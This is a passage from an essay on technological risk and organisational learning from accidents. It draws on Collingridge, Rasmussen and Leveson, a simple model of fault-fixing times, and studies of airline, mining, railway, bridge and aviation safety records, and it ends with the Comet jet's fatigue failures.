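In *Averting Catastrophe* (1988), Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse asked why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States despite many warnings. They accepted that trial and error was normally essential to good decisions, but some errors could affect the whole planet or do permanent damage. Others stayed hidden for a long time. For example, the harm from the pesticide DDT took some 25 years to establish. With more than 60,000 chemicals in commercial use, regulators also could not watch for every error.

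They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect, and had expected to find that regulators had botched the job. Instead they found parts of a sensible system, though regulators had seldom developed it fully. It had five strategies:

1. Protect against the worst outcomes, both by preventing accidents and by limiting the damage if prevention fails.
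2. Where the danger is uncertain, assume the worst instead of the most likely outcome.
3. Test for harm actively, without waiting for it to appear in use.
4. Set priorities, since nobody can study every risk equally.
5. Learn from experience. The Christian Science Monitor's *Handbook of ways to cope with technological risks*, a review of the book, calls this one trial and error.

The early protections are partly meant to keep errors small enough to learn from, so Morone and Woodhouse are closer to Wildavsky than they may first appear. But for dangers that nobody can predict well, Wildavsky would mostly rely on resilience, whereas they would start with strict limits and relax them as evidence came in.

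They admitted that the good American record might be luck, or that some harms had not appeared yet. According to Perrow's encyclopedia entry, after a leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. Those releases did less harm because other conditions for a disaster, such as wind in the wrong direction or a crowded neighbourhood, were missing. At least for chemicals, then, the good record was due partly to luck and not only to deliberate protection.

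Genetic engineering better supports the argument for prevention in advance. In the 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some feared this might create a new epidemic disease. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments. Two years later the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the work, issued rules that banned the most worrying experiments and matched the precautions for the rest to the suspected danger. Riskier work required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them.

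To test a bad case, researchers then put the genes of a mouse tumour virus into gut bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus. As such results accumulated, the institutes relaxed the rules in stages.

Morone and Woodhouse thought the burden of proof now lay with the critics, because scientists had by then carried out thousands of experiments without any known harm to health. The same record reassured Wildavsky. But much of it came from laboratories working under containment rules, so it is weaker evidence about industrial vats and weaker still about organisms that companies release outdoors, where no physical containment would limit the effects of an error.

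## The case that the rate of change decides

Wildavsky and his critics argued mainly about how large a danger is and how well anyone can predict it. Other writers have focused more on whether people learn from errors before the technology changes.

### Why corrections come late

The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know enough about its harms to decide what to change. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

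Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 its makers could have changed almost anything about it, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Today everybody can see these effects, but so many other technologies depend on the car that changing it means changing them too. Collingridge called this *entrenchment*. The UCLA Law Review's *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that a technology's effects become clear only as people deploy it widely and build it into economic life, which is also what entrenches it.

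Collingridge thought it was hopeless to predict the effects of a new technology, so he concentrated on making mistakes easier to correct. He advised people to prefer decisions whose errors they could discover quickly and undo cheaply. In practice this means taking small steps, keeping fixed costs low and leaving several options open. According to Genus and Stirling, his warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, the American space shuttle, prefabricated tower blocks and large irrigation schemes in developing countries.

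He also described ways people fail to notice their mistakes. Energy planners who fear shortages forecast generous growth in demand and build power stations to match. Consumers then adjust to the plentiful supply, so the forecast seems correct. A single expert can also dominate a field, as Kehoe did in research on environmental lead in the 1930s, when his findings led to an incorrect safety threshold.

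### The price of flexibility

Flexibility costs money, as Collingridge admitted. Small plants give up economies of scale, and monitoring takes staff and equipment. Spinrad (1980), in *Scaling and Learning in Nuclear Energy*, writes that companies building the first plants of a new kind want to build large ones soon, because large plants produce more cheaply, but also want to keep the early ones small, because these are partly for practice and rarely make a profit. He expected the best path to lie between the two. Spinrad was writing about costs, but scaling up quickly also leaves a company with less experience of small plants when it builds a large one.

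Croy objects that nobody can know early on how much flexibility is worth having. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution, they could not have worked out the cost of monitoring it either. The mistakes that flexibility guards against may be rare or trivial, and sometimes speed matters more, as in the search for an AIDS treatment. He would have developers pursue some easily corrected options, without requiring every technology to be easy to correct. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, by Liebert and Schmidt (2010), adds that Collingridge was vague about what counts as "early" and "late", and that his criteria, taken strictly, might stop people from developing new technologies at all.

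Collingridge would answer Croy that people can judge flexibility by looking at the system itself. This is partly right. An engineer can tell that a plant with a ten-year lead time will be harder to correct than one with a two-year lead time, without knowing what will go wrong with either. But deciding how much that difference is worth requires some estimate of how often things will go wrong and how badly, so Collingridge still needs some prediction.

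### Laws and managers that fall behind

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Jens Rasmussen (1997), who studied industrial safety for decades at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, treats safety as a control problem with several levels. Governments pass laws, regulators turn them into rules, companies turn the rules into plans, and workers operate the dangerous process. Reports of what went wrong travel back up so that people at each level can make corrections. This works well enough when conditions are stable, but technology in shipping, transport and manufacturing was changing much faster than the way companies managed it, and laws were changing even more slowly.

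Rasmussen saw the effects of fast technological change in accidents involving supertankers and car ferries. Designers and shipyards relied on established practice even though the ships had changed, and they gave captains too little guidance. Captains had always learned much of their work by doing it, which Rasmussen judged no longer adequate when the technology changed so fast.

He reports that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to write a detailed safety rule. Partly for this reason, they came to rely more on a general duty, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognised hazards" likely to cause death or serious harm. Companies then work out the details themselves, which can save years. Critics worried that the duty was too loose to enforce, so regulators made companies document how they met it. The duty also covers only hazards that somebody has recognised,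 so it speeds up fixes but does little to uncover hidden faults.

Several layers of protection can make faults harder to notice. If a plant has four safeguards and workers bypass one to save time, nothing visible happens. Others may be taking shortcuts elsewhere, and none of them can see how many safeguards are left. Rasmussen found this pattern in the case of the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, where people responsible for loading, passenger numbers, schedules and docking had each tried to save time or money. He concluded that if one slip had not caused the accident, another probably would have.

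Rasmussen also distinguished three ways of managing risk, according to how often accidents happen:

| Accidents | Examples | How people make the work safer |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequent and small** | Injuries at work | Count the injuries and act on the statistics |
| **Occasional and medium-sized** | Air crashes, hotel fires, train collisions | Improve the design after each major accident |
| **Very rare and very large** | Nuclear meltdowns | Predict the accident and build independent defences |

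He thought the fast pace of change required rethinking these divisions. The middle row, redesigning after each major accident, is probably the most vulnerable, because it works only if the next accidents would have involved much the same design. The other two rows are less vulnerable because engineers can still count frequent injuries when designs change every few years, and they never relied on experience of meltdowns.

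### Less time to learn

Nancy Leveson has argued since the 1990s that engineers are losing the time they need to learn how new systems behave. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she writes that in the early twentieth century a basic discovery took about 30 years to become a commercial product. By the time she was writing, it took two or three years, and the product might be obsolete in five. She repeats these figures in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) and concludes that engineers no longer have time to learn all the ways a system can behave before people start using it.

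Leveson cites no study for these figures, but some evidence supports the direction of change. The policy researcher Rejeski cites findings that the time to develop and introduce American products fell from 35.5 months in 1990 to 23 months in 1995. For high-tech products it fell from 18 months in 1993 to 10 months in 1998. These times run from the start of a project to its launch, so they can't confirm a fall from 30 years, which Leveson counts from the original discovery. They also don't show how long products stayed in use, which matters more for learning from accidents.

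Leveson also argues that new technology can make old lessons useless. For example, engineers had learned to protect machines against broken parts by fitting spares. This works for valves and relays, which wear out at different times, but a second copy of a program contains the same mistakes as the first. On one experimental NASA aircraft, engineers installed two versions of the control system. All the software problems they found in flight tests came from the extra software that managed the two versions.

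Making every part reliable may not be enough to prevent accidents. The Mars Polar Lander crashed even though its legs and software both worked as specified. When the legs extended above the planet, they produced a brief false signal, as engineers knew such legs would. The software was programmed to treat such a signal as a landing, so it shut down the engines.

Engineers sometimes discard a lesson that still holds. Makers of radiation therapy machines had normally fitted hardware interlocks, which physically prevent a dangerous dose. The designers of the Therac-25 left them out and relied on software. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave several patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, before the company added hardware protection.

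Leveson wanted progress to continue, but with safeguards. Her article for the IEEE Product Safety Engineering Society contrasts two pioneers of electricity. Thomas Edison campaigned against high voltage as too dangerous, while Elihu Thomson also feared it but developed safety devices for it. She thought Thomson's approach more practical. For software, she recommended adding complexity slowly, as engineers gained experience. The Canadian utility Ontario Hydro had done this with a computerised system for shutting down a nuclear reactor, which had only about 6,000 lines of simple code and kept the safety principles of the older hardware. The system proposed for Britain's Sizewell B reactor had 100,000 lines and combined shutdown with ordinary control, although nuclear engineers had long kept the two separate.

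She also called trial and error a very slow way to gather engineering knowledge. Engineers now understand mechanics and materials, so they can build new kinds of bridge quickly without having to find out by trial whether each design will stand. A scientific explanation can therefore save time by replacing some of the trials and by remaining true when the design changes.

### A simple model

A simple model illustrates how these times fit together, though it does not describe any real technology. Suppose one generation of a technology lasts *T* years and contains one hidden fault. Each use has a chance *p* of causing an accident through this fault, and people use the technology *E* times a year, so the fault causes an average of *pE* accidents a year. The first accident reveals the fault, and people then need *τ* years to prepare a fix and get it to every user.

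The fix arrives in time only if the first accident happens at least *τ* years before the generation ends. If *T* is longer than *τ*, the chance that the fault is still uncorrected at the end is

exp(−*pE*(*T* − *τ*))

If *T* is no longer than *τ*, the chance is 100%, because even an accident on the first day would come too late. If people keep using the technology while they prepare the fix, they can expect *pE* × *τ* further accidents in that time.

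The table is based on a fault that causes one accident a year on average and takes two years to fix. It shows what happens with generations of different lengths, and then with ten times as much use. The 30-year totals assume that each new generation removes the old fault but introduces another of the same kind.

| Length of generation | Chance fault is never fixed | Accidents in 30 years | Chance with ten times the use | Accidents with ten times the use |
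|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.03% | 9 | Almost 0% | 63 |
| 3 years | 37% | 26 | 0.005% | 210 |
| 1.5 years | 100% | 30 | 100% | 300 |

With ten-year generations, people nearly always fix the fault and avoid 21 of the 30 accidents it would otherwise have caused. With three-year generations, they fix it in time in most cases but avoid only four accidents, because the fix usually comes near the end of the generation. With generations of a year and a half, they learn nothing in time to use it.

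If use is ten times greater, the first accident comes after about five weeks on average instead of a year. But people can then expect 20 further accidents while they prepare the fix, instead of two. Accidents per use fall, except in the shortest generation, but the total number of accidents rises, much as it did on the early steamboats.

More use also cannot make up for a slow fix. If a fix takes *τ* years and a generation of the technology lasts *T* years, the fault does harm for at least *τ* of every *T* years, so learning can prevent at most a share 1 − *τ*/*T* of the accidents. For a two-year fix and a three-year generation, that limit is a third, however many people use the technology.

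A technology that changes faster needs more use per year, as well as faster fixes, to stay just as safe. Suppose generations last one year instead of ten, and fixes take a fifth of a year instead of two years. At an average of one accident a year, the chance that a fault is never fixed rises from 0.03% to 45%, because a year of use is often too little to reveal the fault in time. Use would have to grow tenfold to bring the chance back to 0.03%.

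Taken together, Rasmussen's and Leveson's figures are worrying. If products become obsolete in five years and a detailed rule takes six to ten, the rule comes too late for the product that prompted it. Manufacturers can often fix the product long before a regulator acts, but rules for fast-changing products should probably cover something that lasts longer than one design.

The rate of change matters much less for very rare faults. If a fault causes an accident once a century, there is a 92% chance that it will still be uncorrected when a ten-year generation ends. With 20-year generations, the chance would still be 84%. For such faults, Weinberg's problem remains at any pace, and people have to rely on prediction or on limiting the damage.

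### When lessons carry over

In the examples so far, each generation starts with an entirely new fault. In practice, designers keep many parts of the old design, along with any faults in them, so lessons about those parts remain useful. Suppose the faulty part has a chance *c* of being kept at each change of generation, and that investigators can carry on with their work if it is. In the example with generations of a year and a half, the chance that the part is dropped before its fault is fixed falls from 100% to 60% if *c* is 50%, and to 27% if *c* is 80%.

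This helps explain why Collingridge recommended small steps and Leveson wanted complexity to grow slowly. A company that changes a tenth of its design every year releases new versions more often than one that replaces everything every five years, but it may learn more from its accidents. The number of versions is therefore a poor safety measure of how fast a technology is changing.

High carry-over also has a drawback, because a fault that stays in the design can keep causing accidents. Leveson worries that engineers learn about a design after it has disappeared, while Collingridge's concern is that car makers learn about theirs when it is too entrenched to change. In the model, entrenchment makes *τ* longer and rapid replacement makes *T* shorter. Rapid replacement can also help with entrenchment, since a company already about to build a new version can often include a fix cheaply.

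### What the model leaves out

People do not have to keep using a dangerous technology while they prepare a fix. If they ground the aircraft or withdraw the product after the first accident, they prevent the *pE* × *τ* further accidents, but everyone loses the use of the technology until it is fixed. Entrenchment also makes it harder to stop using a technology, because people depend on it every day.

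If the fault also produces nine near misses for every accident, and people report and investigate them all, warnings come ten times as often. For a three-year generation, the chance that the fault is never fixed falls from 37% to 0.005%. Ten times the use would lower the chance by the same amount, but with near-miss reports the expected number of accidents during the two years of repair stays at two.

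Testing before release removes some faults, most likely the frequent ones, so those that remain tend to be rarer and take longer to appear in use. A well-tested technology may therefore have fewer accidents, and people may also learn less from each year of its use.

The model is too optimistic in other respects. It assumes that one accident reveals the cause, but many steamboats exploded before anyone could explain why. It also assumes that the fix works. Rasmussen warns that people may respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, and gives radar on ships and anti-lock brakes in cars as examples. If a technology changes quickly and brings many new faults at once, investigators have less time for each, so *τ* may grow as *T* shrinks.

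The model also gives every accident the same weight, however many people it kills. If the first accident would be a catastrophe, a quick fix afterwards does little to make up for the harm, so the case for prevention applies at any rate of change.

When harm takes years to appear, that delay adds to the time needed to fix the problem. If an illness appears 20 years after exposure, even a generation of technology that lasts ten years will have ended long before the first patient falls ill.

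## Does safety come with experience or with time?

Suppose an industry doubles overnight. If people learn safety mainly through use, the accident rate should fall faster, because faults show up sooner. If safety depends more on slow work such as research, engineering and rule-making, the rate will fall no faster than before and there will be more accidents. Wildavsky would probably have expected the first outcome and Leveson the second. Researchers have looked for an answer in records from airlines, mines, railways and rocket launches.

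### Three curves

The *learning curve* comes from studies of manufacturing, which found that the cost of making each item falls as a factory's total output grows. In Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), *Learning from Complexity*, two management researchers apply the idea to airline accidents. In its usual form, the accident rate after *n* units of experience is

*A*(*n*) = *A*₁ × *n*^(−*b*)

Here *A*₁ is the accident rate after the first unit of experience and *b* sets how quickly people learn. If *b* is 0.32, each doubling of experience cuts the accident rate by 20%, so halving the rate takes almost nine times the experience. Each doubling also takes twice as much additional use as the one before.

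A rival curve depends only on the calendar. The rate falls by a steady percentage *g* each year, however much people use the technology:

*A*(*t*) = *A*₀ × e^(−*g* × *t*)

A third kind comes from reliability engineering. A hyperbolic *reliability-growth curve* usually has the form

*A*(*n*) = *A*∞ + *c*/*n*

Engineers remove the common faults early, and the rate then settles towards a floor, *A*∞, that more use does not lower.

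The table compares the three for an imaginary airline industry with a million flights a year and ten accidents per million flights at the end of its first year. It uses a *b* of 0.32, a *g* of 6.4% and a floor of two accidents per million flights.

| Year | Learning curve | Calendar curve | Reliability-growth curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 4 |
| 16 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
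| 32 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

After 16 years the learning curve and the calendar curve give almost the same rate. But if the industry had made ten million flights a year, the learning curve would have reached 4.1 during the second year, while the calendar curve would not have changed.

In *Jet Fighter Accident/Attrition Rates in Peacetime*, Kamins (1968) of RAND, an American research institute, compared methods of this kind on every jet fighter that the Air Force had used substantially by 1963. He preferred a hyperbolic curve to the learning curve because it followed the trends more closely, was easier to use and gave meaningful confidence limits. These are good reasons to choose a curve for forecasting, but a close fit doesn't explain why accidents became rarer.

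Kamins's other findings are more informative about causes. Fighters became more reliable with years of service as long as the Air Force kept maintaining and improving them. He also found that when a company carried over a lot of technical experience from one model to the next, this might improve safety at least as much as adding a second engine.

In the 2000s, Romney Duffey, a nuclear engineer, and John Saull, an aviation safety specialist, proposed a single curve for all industries. In their account, the error rate falls exponentially with experience towards a minimum. They rescaled each industry's experience to run from zero to one, and did the same for the part of its error rate above the minimum. Most of the records then lie near the curve e^(−3*N*), where *N* is the rescaled experience.

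The rescaling probably accounts for much of the similarity between industries. Any record that starts high and levels off will run from about one to about zero on these axes, so two industries can look alike even if one needed a hundred times as much experience as the other. The researcher must also choose what counts as experience (ship-years, flights, hours worked), and a different choice can change the curve's shape. The common curve is therefore weak evidence that all industries learn in the same way.

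### Why experience and time look alike

If use grows by a steady percentage *h* each year, accumulated experience soon grows by about the same percentage. Putting this into the learning curve gives

*A* ∝ e^(−*b* × *h* × *t*)

This is the calendar curve with *g* equal to *b* × *h*. For instance, if traffic grows by 7% a year and *b* is 0.32, the accident rate falls by about 2.2% a year. Both curves fit the record equally well, and more years of steady growth will not distinguish them. To do that, researchers need data from a slump, a sudden expansion, or companies that gained experience at different speeds.

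The economist Nancy Rose used differences between companies. In Rose (1987), *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, she first looked at American airlines as a whole and found that accidents per departure fell by 6.4% a year between 1955 and 1986. She credited most of this to technology, including radar, jet aircraft and better flight simulators. But when she analysed 26 separate airlines and included both the calendar year and each airline's accumulated miles, the calendar explained a fall of only about half a per cent a year, which she could not distinguish from zero. Doubling an airline's experience, by her account, cut its accident rate by 24%. (If that figure is the exponent *b*, as seems possible, the cut is about 15%.)

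Rose still found an effect of experience after controlling for the year, which removes the effect of anything that helped all airlines at once. This is fairly good evidence that experience itself matters. However, she counted miles only from 1954, so in the early years her measure of an airline's experience mostly reflected its size. She partly answers this objection by comparing large and small airlines directly, which showed little consistent difference. The more experienced airlines may still have differed in other ways, such as buying new aircraft sooner.

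All such estimates are uncertain because accidents are rare. In the mid-1980s the major American airlines had 15 to 25 accidents a year in more than five million flights. If the true average is 20, chance will produce anything from about 12 to 29 in most years, while a 6.4% improvement prevents only about one. A researcher comparing two periods with equal amounts of flying would need about 350 accidents in the first period to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in the accident rate. At 20 accidents a year, that would take more than 17 years, and the aircraft would have changed in the meantime.

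Fatal accidents are even rarer, making up at most a fifth of the total. Researchers therefore usually add minor accidents and incidents to get enough cases, and have to assume that whatever reduces these also reduces disasters.

### What airlines learn from

Haunschild and Sullivan collected 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 American airlines between 1983 and 1997. They asked whether an airline's record over three years predicted its later rate, after allowing for its size, age, profits and the severity of its accidents. The effect was small. An airline with five more events in those three years later had about 0.2 fewer per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about 4.

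The variety of causes mattered more. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted causes into 23 categories and gave each event a score,

*V* = −Σ *p* × ln(*p*)

where *p* is the share of causes in each category. An event with a single cause scores zero, and one with four different causes scores 1.39. A typical difference between airlines in this score (one standard deviation) went with about 0.9 fewer events per 100,000 departures.

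An executive told the researchers about two accidents at one airline within a year. A pilot had taken off without de-icing the aircraft, and a maintenance crew had forgotten to replace covers on the engines, which then lost their oil in flight. Each accident alone looked like individual carelessness, but together they led the airline to notice that its emphasis on leaving on time had made both the pilot and the crew rush. Repeated accidents from the same cause were less useful, and reduced later accidents of that kind only when the accidents had a single cause. *How airlines learn from airline accidents* (Kim and Rhee, 2017) reports that American airlines also learned more when a larger share of the causes lay inside the airline.

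The largest airlines, which fly many types of aircraft, did not benefit from variety. Accident rates at airlines with mixed fleets fell instead as the whole industry accumulated miles. But the industry's miles rise every year as technology improves and rules get stricter, so it is again hard to separate the effect of experience from that of time.

### Learning in random data

Several studies compare learning from failure with learning from success. The largest, Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010), examined more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* reports that organisations with past failures were less likely to fail again, and that after a year they kept 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes.

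In 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle *Atlantis* during launch, but the mission succeeded and NASA barely investigated. The next year foam broke off *Columbia*, and all seven astronauts died. Investigators then reviewed 30,000 documents and recommended 29 changes. According to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Madsen and Desai found little significant learning from success, though they allowed that it might happen elsewhere.

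The usual way of measuring whether organisations learn from experience can find learning where there was none. Researchers count an organisation's past successes and failures and test whether each count predicts the next outcome. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) applied this method to 1,000 random outcomes with a constant 1% chance of failure, so that no learning was possible, and repeated the exercise 1,000 times. The method regularly found that past failures made the next failure less likely and that past successes made it more likely.

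Grouping the outcomes by the number of earlier failures shows why. Each complete group is a run of successes followed by one failure, because the failure starts the next group. Each failure therefore comes when the group's count of successes is highest, so the method makes success appear harmful. The running totals also drift in a way that invalidates the ordinary significance test, so false results appear significant far more than 5% of the time.

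Bennett and Snyder examined 111,719 American liver transplants between 1989 and 2011. With the usual method, hospitals appeared to learn from deaths, but the apparent effect was twice as large when the real outcomes were replaced with random ones. They preferred to test whether a death within a day of one transplant changed the risk of death in the next few at the same centre. If anything, the risk rose in the next operation, by about 0.7 percentage points from a base of roughly 1%. Deaths after earlier transplants made no clear difference.

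This better test may miss slow learning, because it covers only the next ten transplants, which took about three months on average. A hospital may need longer than that to find a cause and change its practice. Bennett and Snyder also say that they have not refuted any particular study. The rocket study is the most vulnerable to their criticism, because it used both running totals and reported much the same pattern as random data would produce. Haunschild and Sullivan's results are probably more reliable, because they counted only the last three years, which is closer to what Bennett and Snyder recommend.

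The paper received the Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026. The award committee thought that interviews and fieldwork are more informative on this subject than the large statistical studies, unless researchers apply the remedies. The fieldwork mostly suggests that few organisations learn from failure, which matches what Dutch safety professionals told Drupsteen and her co-authors.

### Other people's accidents

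Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, studied 938 fatal accidents in a sample of 20,864 American coal mines from 1983 to 2006. According to a summary by BYU, Madsen's university, a fatal accident reduced the chance of another at the same mine by about 85% over the next two years. A minor accident reduced the chance of a fatal one by 7% for a year. A fatal accident at any mine reduced the chance of one at other mines across the country by 2.5 to 3%.

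The 85% figure is probably based on very few fatal accidents. An average mine has one every 250 years, so 938 average mines would have seven or eight in two years, and a fall of 85% would leave about one. Mines that have had a fatal accident are likely to be larger or more dangerous than average, which would raise both numbers, but the figure would still be quite uncertain.

The small national effect may matter more than the large local one. At a single average mine, an 85% reduction for two years prevents about 0.007 fatal accidents. With about 39 fatal accidents a year nationwide, a 2.5% reduction prevents about one a year. These national reductions can't fully accumulate, since 39 of them would cut the rate by more than 60% every year. Even if the true national effect is a tenth as large, most of the benefit comes from lessons that reach other mines.

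The evidence from freight railways is similar. Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, analysed the accident costs of large American railways between 1975 and 2001. Railways gained more from their own experience when their accident rates were near their own targets, and more from the experience of others when their rates were far from them. For the same period, Dahlin and Baum (2025), in *My Accident or Yours?*, conclude that railways learned more from others' accidents than from their own. Outside bodies made this possible by investigating accidents, recommending changes and sometimes introducing regulations.

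An industry can accumulate a lot of use and learn little from it if each company keeps its accidents to itself. Rose measured experience in miles flown, which is partly a proxy for the investigating and sharing that happened while airlines flew them.

### Near misses

Near misses improve safety only if people learn from them. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) tested whether American airlines did so from 1990 to 2007 by comparing each airline with itself over time. The airlines' safety improved after accidents, whether their own or others', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. It did not improve after other near misses.

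Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* reports that an airline learned from a near miss only if it belonged to a recognised category that had already caused accidents. Near misses therefore helped least with hidden faults, where people most need a warning.

The crash of Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 shows how experience without accidents can make a risk seem normal. In March 2000 its pilots made a steep, fast approach to a short runway at Burbank in California, and the plane ran through a metal fence and stopped near a petrol station. Pilots had used such approaches before without an accident. On a longer runway this landing would probably have gone unnoticed too.

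Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimate the danger the next time and take more risk, according to a summary Schneier reproduces in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. Near misses can therefore make people less safe if nobody explains how close they came to disaster.

Counts of near misses are also ambiguous. In one month, aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision on the ground five times in 16,433 encounters at Memphis, and eight times in 148,883 at John F. Kennedy airport in New York. The rate at Memphis was nearly six times higher, but neither airport had a taxiway collision that month. Memphis may have been more dangerous, or its staff may have been good at moving aircraft safely at close quarters. Finding out which requires investigating each event.

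### Forgetting

The learning curve assumes that people keep what they learn. In the coal mines, the protective effect of a fatal accident began to fade after two years and was gone after about five. Madsen could not determine the reason from his data, but he suspected staff turnover, which was 37% a year. If every worker were equally likely to leave, only about 10% of those employed at the time of the accident would remain after five years. Airlines seem to forget too, since Haunschild and Sullivan's model fitted better when they counted only the last three years and gave older events less weight.

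Forgetting limits how much experience can achieve. Suppose an organisation gains the same amount of knowledge each year and keeps a share *k* of its stock from one year to the next. The stock then approaches

1/(1 − *k*)

years' worth and stops growing. With the 89% that Madsen and Desai estimated for failures, this is about nine years' worth. With the 34% they estimated for successes, it is only a year and a half's. Their method makes the exact percentages doubtful, but any steady loss has this effect, so an industry of constant size eventually stops improving through experience alone. Success makes matters worse, because fewer accidents mean fewer reminders.

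In 2015 Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler argued that organisations go through a similar cycle of learning and forgetting. In their account, organisations focus on safety after a serious error, then drift back to other goals as the memory fades, until the next serious error.

Judging by bridges, the cycle can also be very slow. In 1977 the British engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker pointed out that major failures had come about 30 years apart, each in a different type of bridge.

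| Bridge | Year of failure | Type | Years since the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dee, England** | 1847 | Trussed iron girder | – |
| **Tay, Scotland** | 1879 | Iron truss | 32 |
| **Quebec, Canada** | 1907 | Steel cantilever | 28 |
| **Tacoma Narrows, United States** | 1940 | Suspension | 33 |
| **Milford Haven, Wales** | 1970 | Steel box girder | 30 |

Sibly and Walker thought that the same thing had happened each time. Engineers introduced a new type of bridge cautiously, and it worked. Their successors then made it longer, lighter or more slender, until something that had hardly mattered in the early bridges made one fail. The deck of the Tacoma Narrows bridge was so narrow and flexible that a moderate wind twisted it apart four months after the bridge opened, although storms had wrecked several suspension bridges a century earlier and engineers of that time had written about the need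 for stiffness.

Five hand-picked cases are poor evidence for a 30-year cycle. Other bridges fell in between, including part of the replacement at Quebec in 1916 and the Silver Bridge in West Virginia, whose collapse in 1967 killed 46 people. The explanation is more convincing than the timing, because 30 years is roughly the length of an engineer's career. By the time a design has been in use that long, most of the engineers who remember its early limits have retired, and their successors may know the formulas but not when they stop working.

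## Aviation: do lessons survive a new generation of aircraft?

Airliners have changed faster than bridges, but the long record suggests that most old lessons remained useful after each redesign. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958–2025* sorts Western-built jets into four generations by their cockpit technology.

| Generation | In service from | What was new | Fatal accidents per million flights |
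|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 1952 | Jet engines, with dials and a simple autopilot | 2.45 |
| **Second** | 1964 | More capable autopilot and automatic throttle | 1.11 |
| **Third** | 1980 | Screens in place of dials (the "glass cockpit") and computers that manage the flight | 0.14 |
| **Fourth** | 1988 | Fly-by-wire, in which computers pass on the pilot's commands and block dangerous manoeuvres | 0.04 |

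Each rate is a ten-year average, but the decades differ. The first generation's ends in about 1981 and the second's in about 2008, when few of those aircraft were still flying, while the last two end in 2025. Part of the fall from 2.45 to 0.04 therefore comes from better radar, airports and training, which helped every aircraft. The rates for third- and fourth-generation jets are easier to compare because they cover the same decade. The newer jets had less than a third as many fatal accidents per flight, though some of that difference may be due to the airlines, since richer and better-run ones tend to buy new aircraft first.

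Airbus also sells most of the newest generation, and its aircraft made 79% of that generation's flights in 2025. Airbus counts the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, as third-generation, and leaves out the Air India Boeing 787 crash that killed 260 people in June 2025 because investigators had not yet classified the cause. Fourth-generation jets made roughly 160 million flights in the decade, so a rate of 0.04 per million flights means six or seven fatal accidents. Adding the Air India crash and both MAX crashes would raise the rate only modestly, to about 0.06.

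### The first years in service

Airbus starts each curve in a generation's tenth year. This is a more serious gap because it leaves out the period when an aircraft's hidden faults are most likely to appear.

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2002) included those years in a chart of how often jets of each generation had accidents that were fatal or left the aircraft beyond repair. The chart plotted the rate by years since introduction, on a scale that ran up to 60 per million departures. The insurer Allianz's *Global Aviation Safety Study* (2014) redrew the chart and concluded that accident rates are higher when aircraft are new and again when they are old. *Are new airliners less safe than older* (mins, 2018), a post on an aviation question-and-answer site, pointed out that the newest generation did worse in its first year or two than every earlier generation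 except the first.

The early part of such a curve depends on very few accidents. If airlines make 50,000 flights with a new type in its first year, one crash gives a rate of 20 per million and no crash gives zero. With one crash, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 110 per million.

Later parts of the curve can mislead too. Allianz gives 27.2 accidents per million departures as the rate for early airliners in their first ten years. In Boeing's report, that figure is the rate for first-generation jets between 1992 and 2001, when the designs were more than 30 years old. Age, cargo work and the airlines that still flew them probably explain much of the high rate. Boeing dropped the chart from its *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* in 2007, explaining that many other factors had shaped the curves and made the chart misleading. Individual cases are a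 better guide to what happens when an aircraft is new.

### The Comet and the Boeing 727

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in May 1952. A year later one broke up in a storm near Calcutta, and investigators blamed the weather. In January 1954 another broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board, and the airline stopped flying its Comets. Investigators did not yet know the cause, so de Havilland made dozens of modifications to guard against every cause its engineers thought likely. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples and killed 21 people.

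Engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a British government laboratory, then put a Comet's fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure inside it to imitate repeated flights. The cabin split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Repeated loading had made cracks grow from openings in the skin, a process called metal fatigue. De Havilland's own fatigue test had missed the problem. Its test section survived about 16,000 cycles because the company had first put it under much higher pressure, which unintentionally made it more resistant to fatigue.

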